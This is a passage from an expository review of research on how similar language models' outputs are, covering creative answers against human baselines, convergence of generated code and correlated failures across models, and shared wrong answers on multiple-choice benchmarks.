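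Changing the prompt also changed the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors on twelve topics, and in some versions of the prompt they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, or told it to avoid what most language models would write. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34%, though fewer answers could be classified under the changed prompts. The models' training data was the same throughout, so a similarity score describes models under a particular prompt, and changing an ordinary prompt can easily remove some of the similarity.

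### What human answers add

The most useful missing baseline is a large set of human answers to the same requests. Two studies offer partial versions of it.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven companies. The tests were to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, to write chains of words in which each word prompts the next, and to list ten words as unrelated as possible. They measured distance as 1 minus cosine similarity, so a higher number means more varied answers. The average distance was 0.46 between models and 0.74 between people for the unusual uses, 0.53 and 0.84 for the word chains, and 0.67 and 0.82 for the unrelated words.

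Models might seem alike only because they format their answers alike. Wenger and Kenett reworded the object test until the models' answers were about as long as people's, and the gap between models and people remained. When they kept only the one-word answers, the gap halved, with distances of 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people, so the form of the answers probably accounted for some of the original gap.

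Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, slightly more so on two tests and slightly less on the third. People gave a wider range of answers of similar quality, so a shortage of good answers cannot fully explain why the models' answers were alike on these tasks.

Shared human writing does not fully explain the gap either. If two models learned the exact distribution of human answers and sampled from it at temperature 1, their answers would differ as much as those of two randomly chosen people. Models can be more alike than people only if something gives the common answers extra weight. Post-training can do this, as the falling entropy of OLMo's one-word answers showed, and so can a low temperature. The training text may also be less varied than the answers people give when a test asks them to be inventive.

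In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger describes starting from the hunch that commercial models would lack variety because they had all trained on the entire internet and had the same goal. The experiment measured variety but did not vary the training data, so it could not test the hunch, though one comparison came close. Five models from Meta's Llama family, which presumably had more training in common than models from rival companies, had an average distance of 0.441 on an extended object test, against 0.445 for the unrelated models, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result counts slightly against the view that more shared data means more similar answers, but with five models the test had almost no power to detect a small effect.

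The second study, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), used 390 ordinary requests in 13 languages that volunteers had answered for a public dataset. The researchers gave the same requests to 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. With the embedding model that Jiang and colleagues used, answers by different people had an average similarity of 0.657, and answers by different models had an average of 0.750. For 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than different people's answers were.

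This gap of 0.093 is much smaller than the one between related and unrelated requests. It is also less certain than it looks, because most requests had only about three human answers and the models wrote about four times as much as the people did (2,337 characters on average against 585). Cutting the answers to 500 characters hardly changed the within-model results, but Davey and colleagues did not repeat this check, or try a second embedding model, for the comparison between different models.

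The following scores all come from that embedding model. The studies used different requests and models, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Answers compared | Cosine similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models, unrelated requests | 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Different people, same request | 0.66 (average) | Davey and colleagues |
| Models, same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 (medians) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
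| Different models, same request | 0.75 (average) | Davey and colleagues |
| Different models, same request | 0.71 to 0.82 (averages for pairs of models) | Jiang and colleagues |
| One model answering repeatedly | 0.86 (average) | Davey and colleagues |

Low similarity can also indicate failure. All eight pairs of models that were less alike than people included one of two very small models, whose answers became incoherent in languages other than English. Basque, one of the three languages the models translated into worst, was the only language in which different models were less alike than different people. The better a model translated into a language, the more its own repeated answers tended to resemble each other, compared with people's answers. Ability and similarity are therefore linked even for requests with no correct answer, although the study was observational and cannot show that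 one causes the other.

Language models differ from a human baseline in their training text, design, post-training and learning from each other. If models' answers are more alike than people's, at least one of these differences is probably responsible, but the comparison can't show which. People's answers aren't independent either, since people share schools, books and proverbs.

Better human baselines are also becoming harder to collect, because people paid to answer questions online may submit a chatbot's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried three requests and discarded the results because they suspected models had written most of the submissions. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 recruits as suspected bots, then compared the remaining answers with older ones collected in person before chatbots were common. The older answers were about as varied as the new ones, but they are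 public, and some models may have trained on them.

None of these human comparisons covers programming. The matching baseline for code would be the similarity between programs that different people wrote for the same problem, at the same level of skill and without a model's help. That similarity would probably be higher than for metaphors, because a program has to run.

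## Why well-structured problems such as programming narrow the answers

A program has to run and produce the right results, which rules out almost every possible answer before habit or taste matters. The shared-capability explanation is therefore strongest here, because two models could learn to program from entirely different text and still write the same short function.

### How a specification, a compiler and tests narrow the answers

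Suppose a user asks for a function that takes a date and returns the day of the week. This specification determines the correct output for every date, so programs can be tested in a way that a metaphor about time cannot. The compiler or interpreter rejects code that breaks the language's grammar, and tests check the program's output on chosen dates. A function that picked weekdays at random would pass one test with probability 1/7 and twenty tests with probability (1/7)²⁰, or about one in 80 quadrillion. If two models both write programs that pass all twenty tests, the programs must agree on those dates, whether or not the models were trained on the same web pages.

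Post-training that rewards programs for passing tests also tends to narrow the answers. Suppose that two models each use approach A 50% of the time and approach B 10% of the time, and that they make different mistakes in the remaining 40%. A program from one model would then use the same approach as a program from the other 26% of the time (0.25 + 0.01). If training removed the faulty programs but kept the ratio of A to B, the shares would become 83% and 17%, and the models would match 72% of the time, even though the amount of text they had in common had not changed.

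Real training can also shift the balance between the correct approaches. When the reward depends only on correctness, every passing program earns the same credit, so training most often reinforces the approach the model already uses most. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) measured the result with JPlag, a plagiarism detector for code that largely ignores variable names and formatting. They trained three small open models on three collections of programming problems and made 2,745 comparisons of how alike a model's programs for one problem were before and after training. The programs became more alike in 57% and less alike in 36%. The average change was small, about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

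A different reward reversed the effect. When a program earned credit only if every other attempt in its group failed, the programs became more varied in 67% of comparisons. Le Bronnec and colleagues also tried a bonus for dissimilar programs. On basic Python problems, this raised the average difference between one model's programs from 0.31 to 0.93, and the share that passed rose from 79% to 90%. The tests evidently allowed many differently built programs that the model had not been writing. The experiment compared each model only with itself, so it does not measure how much the reward makes different models' programs alike.

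### The layers of one small function

Correct programs can still differ in many ways. Here are two Python functions that return the most frequent word in a list:

```python
def most_frequent(words):
    counts = {}
    for w in words:
        counts[w] = counts.get(w, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

```python
from collections import Counter

def top_word(items):
    return Counter(items).most_common(1)[0][0]
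```

The two functions return the same word for every non-empty list, and both break ties by choosing the word that appears first. Yet they share hardly any text beyond the words and punctuation that Python requires, so their measured similarity depends on whether a test compares their behaviour or their wording.

They also share a possible bug, because both crash if the list is empty. Whether this is a mistake depends on the specification, which doesn't cover empty lists.

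A third version, `max(set(words), key=words.count)`, rereads the whole list for each different word. With a million different words, that takes a trillion comparisons. A time limit would rule this version out on a list that long, but it would pass a test on ten words.

| Layer | Example | Does the task settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Returning "oak" for the list oak, ash, oak | Yes, wherever the specification is clear |
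| Algorithm | Keeping running counts, or rereading the list for each word | Only if some algorithms are too slow or use too much memory |
| Library | `Counter`, or a plain dictionary | Rarely |
| Structure | A loop, or a single expression | No |
| Names | `words` or `items` | No, except for names that other code relies on |
| Comments | None, or one above each step | No |
| Bugs | Crashing on an empty list | No, but the task can make a particular mistake tempting |

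Anyone who claims that models' programs vary little needs to specify the layer, such as structure or wording. Le Bronnec and colleagues compare two pairs of programs that find the largest value in a mixed list. The first pair is more alike in structure than the second (1.00 against 0.68 on JPlag) but scores lower for shared words (0.45 against 0.56).

Nogueira and colleagues compared their twelve models using CodeBLEU, a code-similarity score, with syntax and data flow weighted at 40% each and two measures of wording at 10% each. The average was 0.58 for C++ programs and 0.41 for Python programs. Most of that gap came from the wording, while the syntax and data flow scores were closer, so the Python programs differed more in how they expressed a computation than in the computation itself.

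Even the behaviour of programs converges only if the models can solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for five programs for each of 829 problems and compared their outputs, text and syntax separately. For 76% of the problems in one contest collection, the five programs did not all give the same output on any test. The figure was 48% for a collection of short, hand-written problems. Current models solve far more of these problems, so their programs should behave more alike, but the outputs can still differ this much on problems that are hard for the models.

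### How many algorithms the task allows, and how many the models use

People's solutions to the same problem show how much variety the task allows. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) made an early comparison of human and model solutions, using 100 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, it compared 20 correct human programs with at least 20 correct programs each from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' programs used a narrower range of algorithms. A plagiarism checker gave the human programs a score of zero on every problem and the models' programs very high scores.

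Some of this narrowing was an improvement, because leaving out slow algorithms makes the answers both better and more alike. The models' programs tended to run faster and use less memory than the human ones, and they were more than twice as likely to be correct. But Wu and colleagues measured variety only among correct programs, so the models' higher accuracy can't explain the difference in variety. They describe the human programs as a sample of the models' training data, but this was an educated guess, because neither company publishes its corpus.

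In *DivAlgo*, a later and much larger study that also compared different models, Jangra and Muresan (2026) collected 50 programs from each of 24 models for each of 1,000 contest problems. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly a count of different solutions, calculated from the cosine similarities between embeddings of the programs. Twenty programs split evenly between two completely unrelated algorithms would score 2, and twenty unrelated programs would score 20.

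Human solutions, about 25 for a typical problem, scored 14.27 for variety on average. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84. Pooling the programs of all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69, so models from many different companies were mostly choosing among the same few algorithms. The human solutions show that these problems allow more variety than that, so the task alone can't account for the similarity.

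Lack of ability explains only part of the narrowing. When Jangra and Muresan repeatedly asked one model, Gemma 4 31B, for a solution unlike its earlier ones, its programs scored 8.83, more than the 24 models together had scored under the ordinary prompt. When the comparison was limited to 25 correct solutions from each side, it reached 70.5% of the human score. The model could therefore use approaches it did not normally use. But some approaches remained hard for the models. When the researchers named an approach that a model did not normally use, the share of programs that followed it rose only from 15% to 35%.

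The models also tended to choose the algorithm that more people had chosen, with a correlation of about 0.7. Shared training data could cause this, because the popular algorithm appears more often in the text. But the algorithm could also be popular because it is the easiest to think of or get right, and models might choose it for the same reason, which could produce the same correlation.

The size of the gap between people and models is uncertain. Jangra and Muresan built the collection from problems for which they could find two dissimilar human solutions, so it probably overstates how much human solutions vary on contest problems in general. Their embedding model also measures the similarity of algorithms only roughly. Given one pair of programs that a panel of larger models had labeled alike and one pair labeled different, it ranked the two pairs correctly about 73% of the time. Some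 of the human score may therefore reflect differences in style rather than in algorithm.

Separate experiments confirm that the specification often leaves the choice of algorithm open. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, added irrelevant details, such as a project codename or a colour theme, to prompts for 11 tasks. Across 46,535 runs, these details shifted the share of programs using a particular kind of algorithm by up to 100 percentage points, even though the programs passed the same tests. Two models could therefore agree on an algorithm under one prompt and disagree under another with the same specification.

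### Libraries, languages and style

The choice of library, a package of ready-made code, is usually a matter of convenience. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library, but did not say which. All eight models used the same three libraries most often, NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it.

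Twist and colleagues also treat the number of different libraries each model used, only 32 to 39, as a sign of low variety. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the reference solutions used only 34 and the tasks may not have called for more.

On larger projects, agreement between the models varied by project. All eight models used the libraries Requests and Beautiful Soup in all 100 attempts at starting a program that collects data from web pages. For a program that spreads work over many computers, Llama and Mistral models always used Dask, while a Qwen model always used Ray. The models were probably trained on much of the same public code, but that did not lead them all to use the same library.

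The choice of programming language shows the same mixture. For ordinary benchmark tasks that named no language, each of the eight models used Python at least 90% of the time. Python is a sensible choice for most short tasks, so this agreement needs no special explanation. Twist and colleagues then chose five projects where the need for speed or memory control made Python a poor choice. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for such work. But the models split on one project, a web server that handles many requests at once. Five mainly used JavaScript, two used Python and one used Go.

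Models often write code in a different language from the one they recommend. When Twist and colleagues asked them to rank languages for the same five projects, the top recommendation matched the language that the model mostly used in only 7 of 40 cases. The preference for Python is therefore more like a habit than a judgement that it is the best tool. Because a plain sample of GitHub would be more balanced, Twist and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that developers give Python extra weight when they assemble training data or during post-training. Post-training could also turn a mild preference learned from the data into a near-certainty by narrowing the model's range of answers.

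Newer models use Python less uniformly. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models rebuilt existing programs from scratch and chose the language themselves. Across 1,800 runs, they used Python 36% of the time, Rust 25% and Go 20%. The tasks were different, so the change may not be due to the models alone. The original program also seems to have influenced the choice, because models rebuilt 70% of the Go programs in Go.

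The rebuilt programs that passed at least three quarters of the tests had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the human versions. Few tests depend on how many files a program has, so the models' common tendency to write a few large files is mostly arbitrary. Some of the difference in length may come from features that the models failed to rebuild.

Programs by different models differ most in style. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, trained a classifier on simple features such as program length and comment density. It identified which of seven models had written a program 48% of the time, compared with 17% for always guessing the most common model, and it confused models from the same family more often than unrelated ones. Models also differ from people in style. According to *code_transformed* (2025), they can closely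 imitate a human solution if given one, but their own solutions to the same problems look quite different.

Rashidi's data also include a choice that the task does settle, which is how to protect stored passwords. Every program the models wrote for this task scrambled the passwords with a strong method. That is standard security advice, so capable programmers should agree on it. Only one of the six human answers from Stack Overflow followed it, but six is a small sample, and some answers on the site are many years old.

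### Programming compared with other kinds of request

No study seems to have fairly tested whether models are more alike in programming than in other fields. A fair test would give the same models both kinds of request, score all the answers with one measure, and compare each set with human answers. Existing results can't be compared directly, because a CodeBLEU score of 0.55 for programs and a cosine similarity of 0.75 for chatbot answers are on unrelated scales.

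Wu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, since they studied both book reviews and code. In both fields, each model's answers varied less than human ones. They measured the reviews mainly by how positive they were, and the code by its algorithms and structure, so the amounts of narrowing are not comparable. The causes may also differ. Almost uniformly positive reviews went to 2.8% of the books from reviewers on the website Goodreads, 5.9% from the base model Llama 2 and 82.1% from its chat version. Post-training must therefore have caused most of the narrowing in the reviews. The need for a correct answer does not explain it, because a negative review would not have failed any test. Wu and colleagues could not repeat this comparison for code, because the open models were too weak to solve the problems.

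### Why unrelated programs fail together

The task can also make programs fail on the same inputs. Engineers have studied this since the late 1970s, when Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. It works best if the versions fail independently, so that when one is wrong the others are usually right.

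In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran them on a million random inputs, and several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, chiefly in geometry.

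Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in 1985 why this should happen. In their model, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, which makes it a measure of the input's difficulty. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is above zero unless every input is equally hard.

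The same calculation works for whole tasks. Suppose programs fail 1% of the time on half of the tasks and 39% of the time on the other half. The average failure rate is 20%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of tasks. The true figure is (0.01² + 0.39²)/2, or 7.6%. This can happen even if the programmers have nothing in common, because the same tasks are hard for both.

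Programming problems vary widely in difficulty for language models. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 100 recently published problems. The models' programs passed 90.6% of the time on the 20 easy problems, 62.2% on the 50 medium ones and 34.0% on the 30 hard ones. Two unrelated models with these pass rates would both fail on 20.4% of the problems. If all the problems were equally hard, two unrelated models with the same overall failure rate of 40.6% would both fail on only 16.5%. The true difference is probably larger, because problems within a tier also differ in difficulty.

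Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed in two different ways. Their version replaces the variance with the covariance between the two groups' difficulties, which can be negative. If one group fails 1% of the time on the first half of the tasks and 39% on the second, and the other group does the reverse, one program from each group will fail together on only 0.39% of tasks, about a tenth of the rate under independence. Better development also reduces joint failures. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which trained programmers working from a stable specification had far fewer of them.

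For language models, a problem's difficulty depends on their training as well as the task. A problem that requires an obscure library will be hard for every model whose training text hardly mentions it. Gaps shared by two corpora can therefore raise the covariance, just as a trap in the problem can. The statistical model also assumes that each program is drawn independently from all the programs that might have been written. Salako and Strigini questioned this assumption for human teams, according to the survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014). The assumption is also in dispute for language models, because they may have learned from the same pages.

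### Repeating the experiment with language models

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models that can run and correct their own programs. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed an entry test of 200 inputs. They then ran these 48 on a million random inputs, as Knight and Leveson had done. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. These figures understate the contrast, because a single program that failed 10,469 times accounts for most of the expected 115.

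Using a different language or agent system often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle also contains them.

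The geometry seems to be hard for both people and machines, since the human programmers of 1986 also made most of their shared mistakes in geometric calculations. This supports difficulty as the cause, but it does not rule out shared learning material. Ron and colleagues list shared training text as a possible cause of their result, and they note that the students in the original experiment had shared a curriculum.

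Nogueira and colleagues found joint failures on a wider range of problems. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if the two failed independently. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than expected. On edge cases such as the largest allowed input, 72% did. In one problem, many programs counted step by step where a single calculation would do, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs. Different programmers could easily make that mistake separately, because the slow method is the obvious one.

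Nogueira and colleagues doubt that memorised solutions caused the joint failures. They argue that a memorised solution would be correct, and that if memorisation were the cause, the strongest models would have failed together the most, but they failed together the least. The first argument is not conclusive, because people also post wrong solutions online. The second is better evidence, though it does not rule out shared gaps in the training data, which stronger models may have filled. They also acknowledge that their baseline treats tests of the same type as equally hard, so uneven difficulty could produce some of the excess joint failures without any shared source.

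Joint failures reduce the benefit of using several programs but don't remove it. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, a majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the programs all came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected gain. No combination beat the best single model. Ron and colleagues got better results on their one task, where voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

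Almeida and colleagues applied the models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller to programs from 14 language models. For comparison, they used human programs from an online contest site, written before language models could have influenced them. They divided the average failure rate of single programs by that of pairs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail. In the example with easy and hard tasks, this ratio would be 0.20/0.076, or 2.6, compared with 5 under independence. They found that pairing programs improved reliability, especially when the two came from different sources, but the size of the gain depended on the task, the programming language and the sampling settings.

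### Failing on the same task and making the same mistake

The difficulty model predicts when two programs will both be wrong, but not that they will give the same wrong answer. If two programs both fail on 7.6% of tasks, and each failing program is equally likely to give any of 20 wrong answers, they would give the same wrong answer on 7.6/20, or about 0.4%, of tasks.

A much higher rate needs a further explanation. One wrong answer may be especially tempting, as the circle through all three points was in the missile program, so the task could produce identical mistakes in models that share no training text. The task is a much less plausible explanation when two models give the same peculiar detail, such as the same invented name for a software package.

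## What shared mistakes show

If two models both name Canberra as the capital of Australia, they could have learned it from any of millions of pages. If both add that the same nonexistent river runs through the city, they probably have a common source, because such a peculiar mistake is unlikely to arise twice independently. The same is true of the misspelled variable name in the earlier example. The common source could be shared training data or the same teacher model.

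### The same rule for manuscripts and exams

Textual critics, who reconstruct ancient works from handwritten copies, have long used shared errors to work out which copies are related. Two manuscripts that agree on the correct text may each have inherited it from the author's original by a separate route. If both leave out the same line for no obvious reason, one probably descends from the other, or both from a lost copy that lacked the line. Paul Maas, a German classicist who set out the method in 1927, accepted a shared error as proof that two manuscripts were related only if two scribes were unlikely to make it independently. Scribes often jumped from one occurrence of a word to the next and left out everything in between, so a shared gap of this kind is weak evidence of a relationship.

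Statisticians use the same reasoning to detect copying in multiple-choice exams. Suppose two candidates get the same ten four-option questions wrong and choose the same wrong option on at least nine of them. If every wrong option were equally likely, this would happen to about one such pair in 2,800. But if some wrong options are so tempting that two candidates who both miss a question choose the same one 70% of the time, it would happen to about one pair in seven. An investigator therefore needs to know how other candidates answered those questions before accusing anyone.

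### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to two public leaderboards. One held the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The other, Stanford's HELM, held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at the questions both got wrong. Models choosing at random among the wrong options would have chosen the same one on 12.7% of these questions on the first leaderboard and 33.3% on HELM. The actual averages were 42.3% and 60%. Every pair on the first leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

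Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate the relationship between two models' features and how often they agreed when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if the models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, where the architecture was often unknown, agreement was only 2.2 points higher for models from the same company. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was 13.5 points higher on HELM and 5 points higher on the first leaderboard. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched jobs, the effect of a common company was not statistically significant.

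Models from the same company probably share much more training data than models from rival companies. The small effects of coming from the same company therefore suggest that extra overlap adds little to agreement that is already high. They can't show how much of that agreement comes from data that all the companies use.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100. They chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of these, all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between them. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which appears to be an extension of the other, matched on 97% of their joint errors. Similar training data is very unlikely to produce a 99.87% match, since models from the same company usually agree far less. Either text-unicorn or Palmyra may derive from the other, both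 may derive from a third model, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers twice. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

An earlier analysis, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* by Bradley (2024), compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. For each pair of models, Bradley measured how many standard deviations their agreement on wrong answers was above the level expected from random choice. The lowest score was 3.0 and the median was 13.2, so chance is a very poor explanation. But these scores grow with the number of questions as well as the size of the excess. In a typical pair, both models got about 4,600 of the same questions wrong. With that many, 13 standard deviations is an excess of only about six percentage points, much less than Kim and colleagues found.

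Llama 3 70B Instruct made errors unlike those of every other model, but its base model did not. The two have the same pretraining data, so post-training can evidently change which wrong answers a model gives.

All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong. If the models had chosen randomly among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. Its actual share ranged fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, but six of those questions had a mistaken answer key or more than one correct option.

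### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Looking only at joint errors discards most of the answers of accurate models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that uses all the answers and corrects for accuracy. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), but works with the models' probabilities. To find the observed agreement on a question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, then add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is the earlier chance formula, adapted to any number of options, with p₁ and p₂ now standing for the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option:

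p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

where k is the number of options in a question.

CAPA uses the probabilities that models give each option, which prevents small differences from looking large. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost the same. The observed agreement is 50%. If the second model instead gives the options 99% and 1%, the top answers match, but the observed agreement is only 51%. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas error consistency, the older measure it builds on, counts them as agreement.

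CAPA corrects for average accuracy but not for uneven question difficulty or tempting wrong options. In the earlier example, two models with 60% accuracy made independent errors within the easy half and the hard half of a test. They would score 0.20 on CAPA, although the only thing they have in common is which questions are hard for them.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to the others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer to avoid counting similarity caused by a company reusing its own models. Two developers could still have used the same teacher model. On two collections of difficult questions, more accurate models were more similar to each other, and the pattern held within individual subjects.

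### Why accurate models share more of their errors

This trend may not be a sign of shared data, even though one might expect ability alone to lead models to correct answers and not to the same mistakes. The errors that accurate models still make come disproportionately from hard questions, questions with a trap, and questions with a faulty answer key.

Errors in the answer key can greatly increase how often two models appear to make the same mistake. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong option marked as correct, and two models share no training data and make real errors that are independent and evenly spread. If each model has a 50% chance of finding the true answer to any question, they will give the same answer on about 34% of the questions both are marked wrong on, which is close to the chance rate. If each has a 95% chance, that figure rises to about 87%, because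 they rarely both make a real error but usually both give the true answer to the 20 faulty questions. Their CAPA score rises from 0.01 to 0.26.

Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain the trend. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. This is evidence against the difficulty explanation, but the test is imprecise because it averages over two kinds of hard question. On some, the models choose different answers, and on others they all choose the same one.

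Shared data would also make models' errors more alike as the models become more capable. Larger training sets increase both ability and overlap, and some of the shared pages repeat the same misconceptions. Goel and colleagues also found a stronger trend among models tuned to follow instructions, so similar post-training may contribute. Rising agreement on errors is therefore poor evidence for choosing between shared data and shared capability.

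### Wrong options that attract every solver

The design of multiple-choice exams makes shared mistakes more likely. *FinExam-10K* (2026) examined 369 difficult finance questions that at least one model got wrong. On the median question, 92% of the wrong answers were the same option. Random choice would have given 61%, which is high because each question had only two or three wrong options. On 148 questions, every wrong answer was the same. The paper warns that this need not mean the models share an internal cause, because exam writers build wrong options around plausible mistakes.

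The same caution applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper describes these errors as shared misconceptions, often caused by an attractive wrong option. A law student could choose the same option without having read any of the models' training data.

A question-level baseline allows for such traps by estimating how tempting each option is from the answers of other models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) built one for 38 models and ten sets of questions. They looked at the cases in which at least one model of a pair was wrong, and asked how often both gave the same wrong answer. If the models have error rates e₁ and e₂, the expected rate is

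[e₁e₂/(e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂)] × h

The part in brackets is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The term h is the average chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, estimated from the other 36 models. If each model is wrong 30% of the time and h is 0.6, the expected rate is about 11%.

Tempting wrong options accounted for much of the agreement between models. On multiple-choice questions, wrong answers from different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if models chose evenly among the wrong options. Some agreement remained above the stricter baseline, which allows for tempting options. On a scale where 0 is the expected level and 1 is complete agreement, this remaining agreement averaged 0.17 for the 20% of model pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the 20% whose writing was least alike.

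This remainder does not measure the effect of shared data. Like any adjustment for tempting options, the baseline also removes misconceptions that all the models learned from the same pages, which lowers the remainder. The formula uses each model's average error rate, as if every question were equally hard, so joint failures due to difficulty stay in the remainder and raise it.

Differences between pairs are more informative, because all the pairs faced the same questions. Tieman and Markou measured the similarity of two models' answers to unrelated, open-ended requests by compressing the answers together. Texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed this way. They then subtracted the similarity that length and character frequencies could explain. Pairs whose texts were less alike shared fewer wrong answers, even after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning.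 The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but was negative on all ten sets of questions. Traps in the questions cannot easily explain why some pairs are more alike than others, but overlapping training data, similar post-training or a common teacher model could.

Models from the same family should show such kinship most clearly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models from five families judge true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier. They split the chance that two models both accept a false claim into two parts:

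e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With one type of classifier, ρ averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. For two models with error rates of 30%, the chance of a joint error would be 16.6% within a family and 14.5% between families, compared with 9% if the errors were independent. More than two thirds of the excess therefore remains when the models come from different families. Either training data overlap almost as much between families as within them, or most of the correlation comes from the difficulty of the claims. A model can also be wrong about a false claim in only one way, so these errors cannot be distinctive in the way that a scribe's can.

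Two models may also give matching answers because of habits unrelated to the question, such as a preference for option C. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for this when comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. It shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserved how often the model chose each letter. The models' actual wrong answers matched more often than the shuffled ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 12 matches to analyse, the test could have missed a substantial effect.

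### What people's mistakes add

Human errors provide a baseline that does not depend on other models. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) used 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students. When models erred, they chose the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Of one small Qwen model's errors, 54% matched the students' most common wrong option, 31% the second most common and 15% the third.

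Two models that independently picked answers at those rates would give the same wrong answer on about 41% of the questions they both missed. The figure would be higher if some questions have more tempting wrong answers than others, as they surely do. Wrong answers that tempt people could therefore explain part of the gap between the 33% agreement expected by chance on HELM and the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed, although the two studies used different questions.

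Shared data may not explain the rest of the gap, and it may contribute to the part that people's mistakes explain, because models may have learned the students' misconceptions from what people write. Models may also share habits that people lack. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), the rates at which models chose each wrong option on 502 reading questions had a correlation of only 0.32 with the rates for people, so models were evidently often drawn to wrong options that attracted people less.

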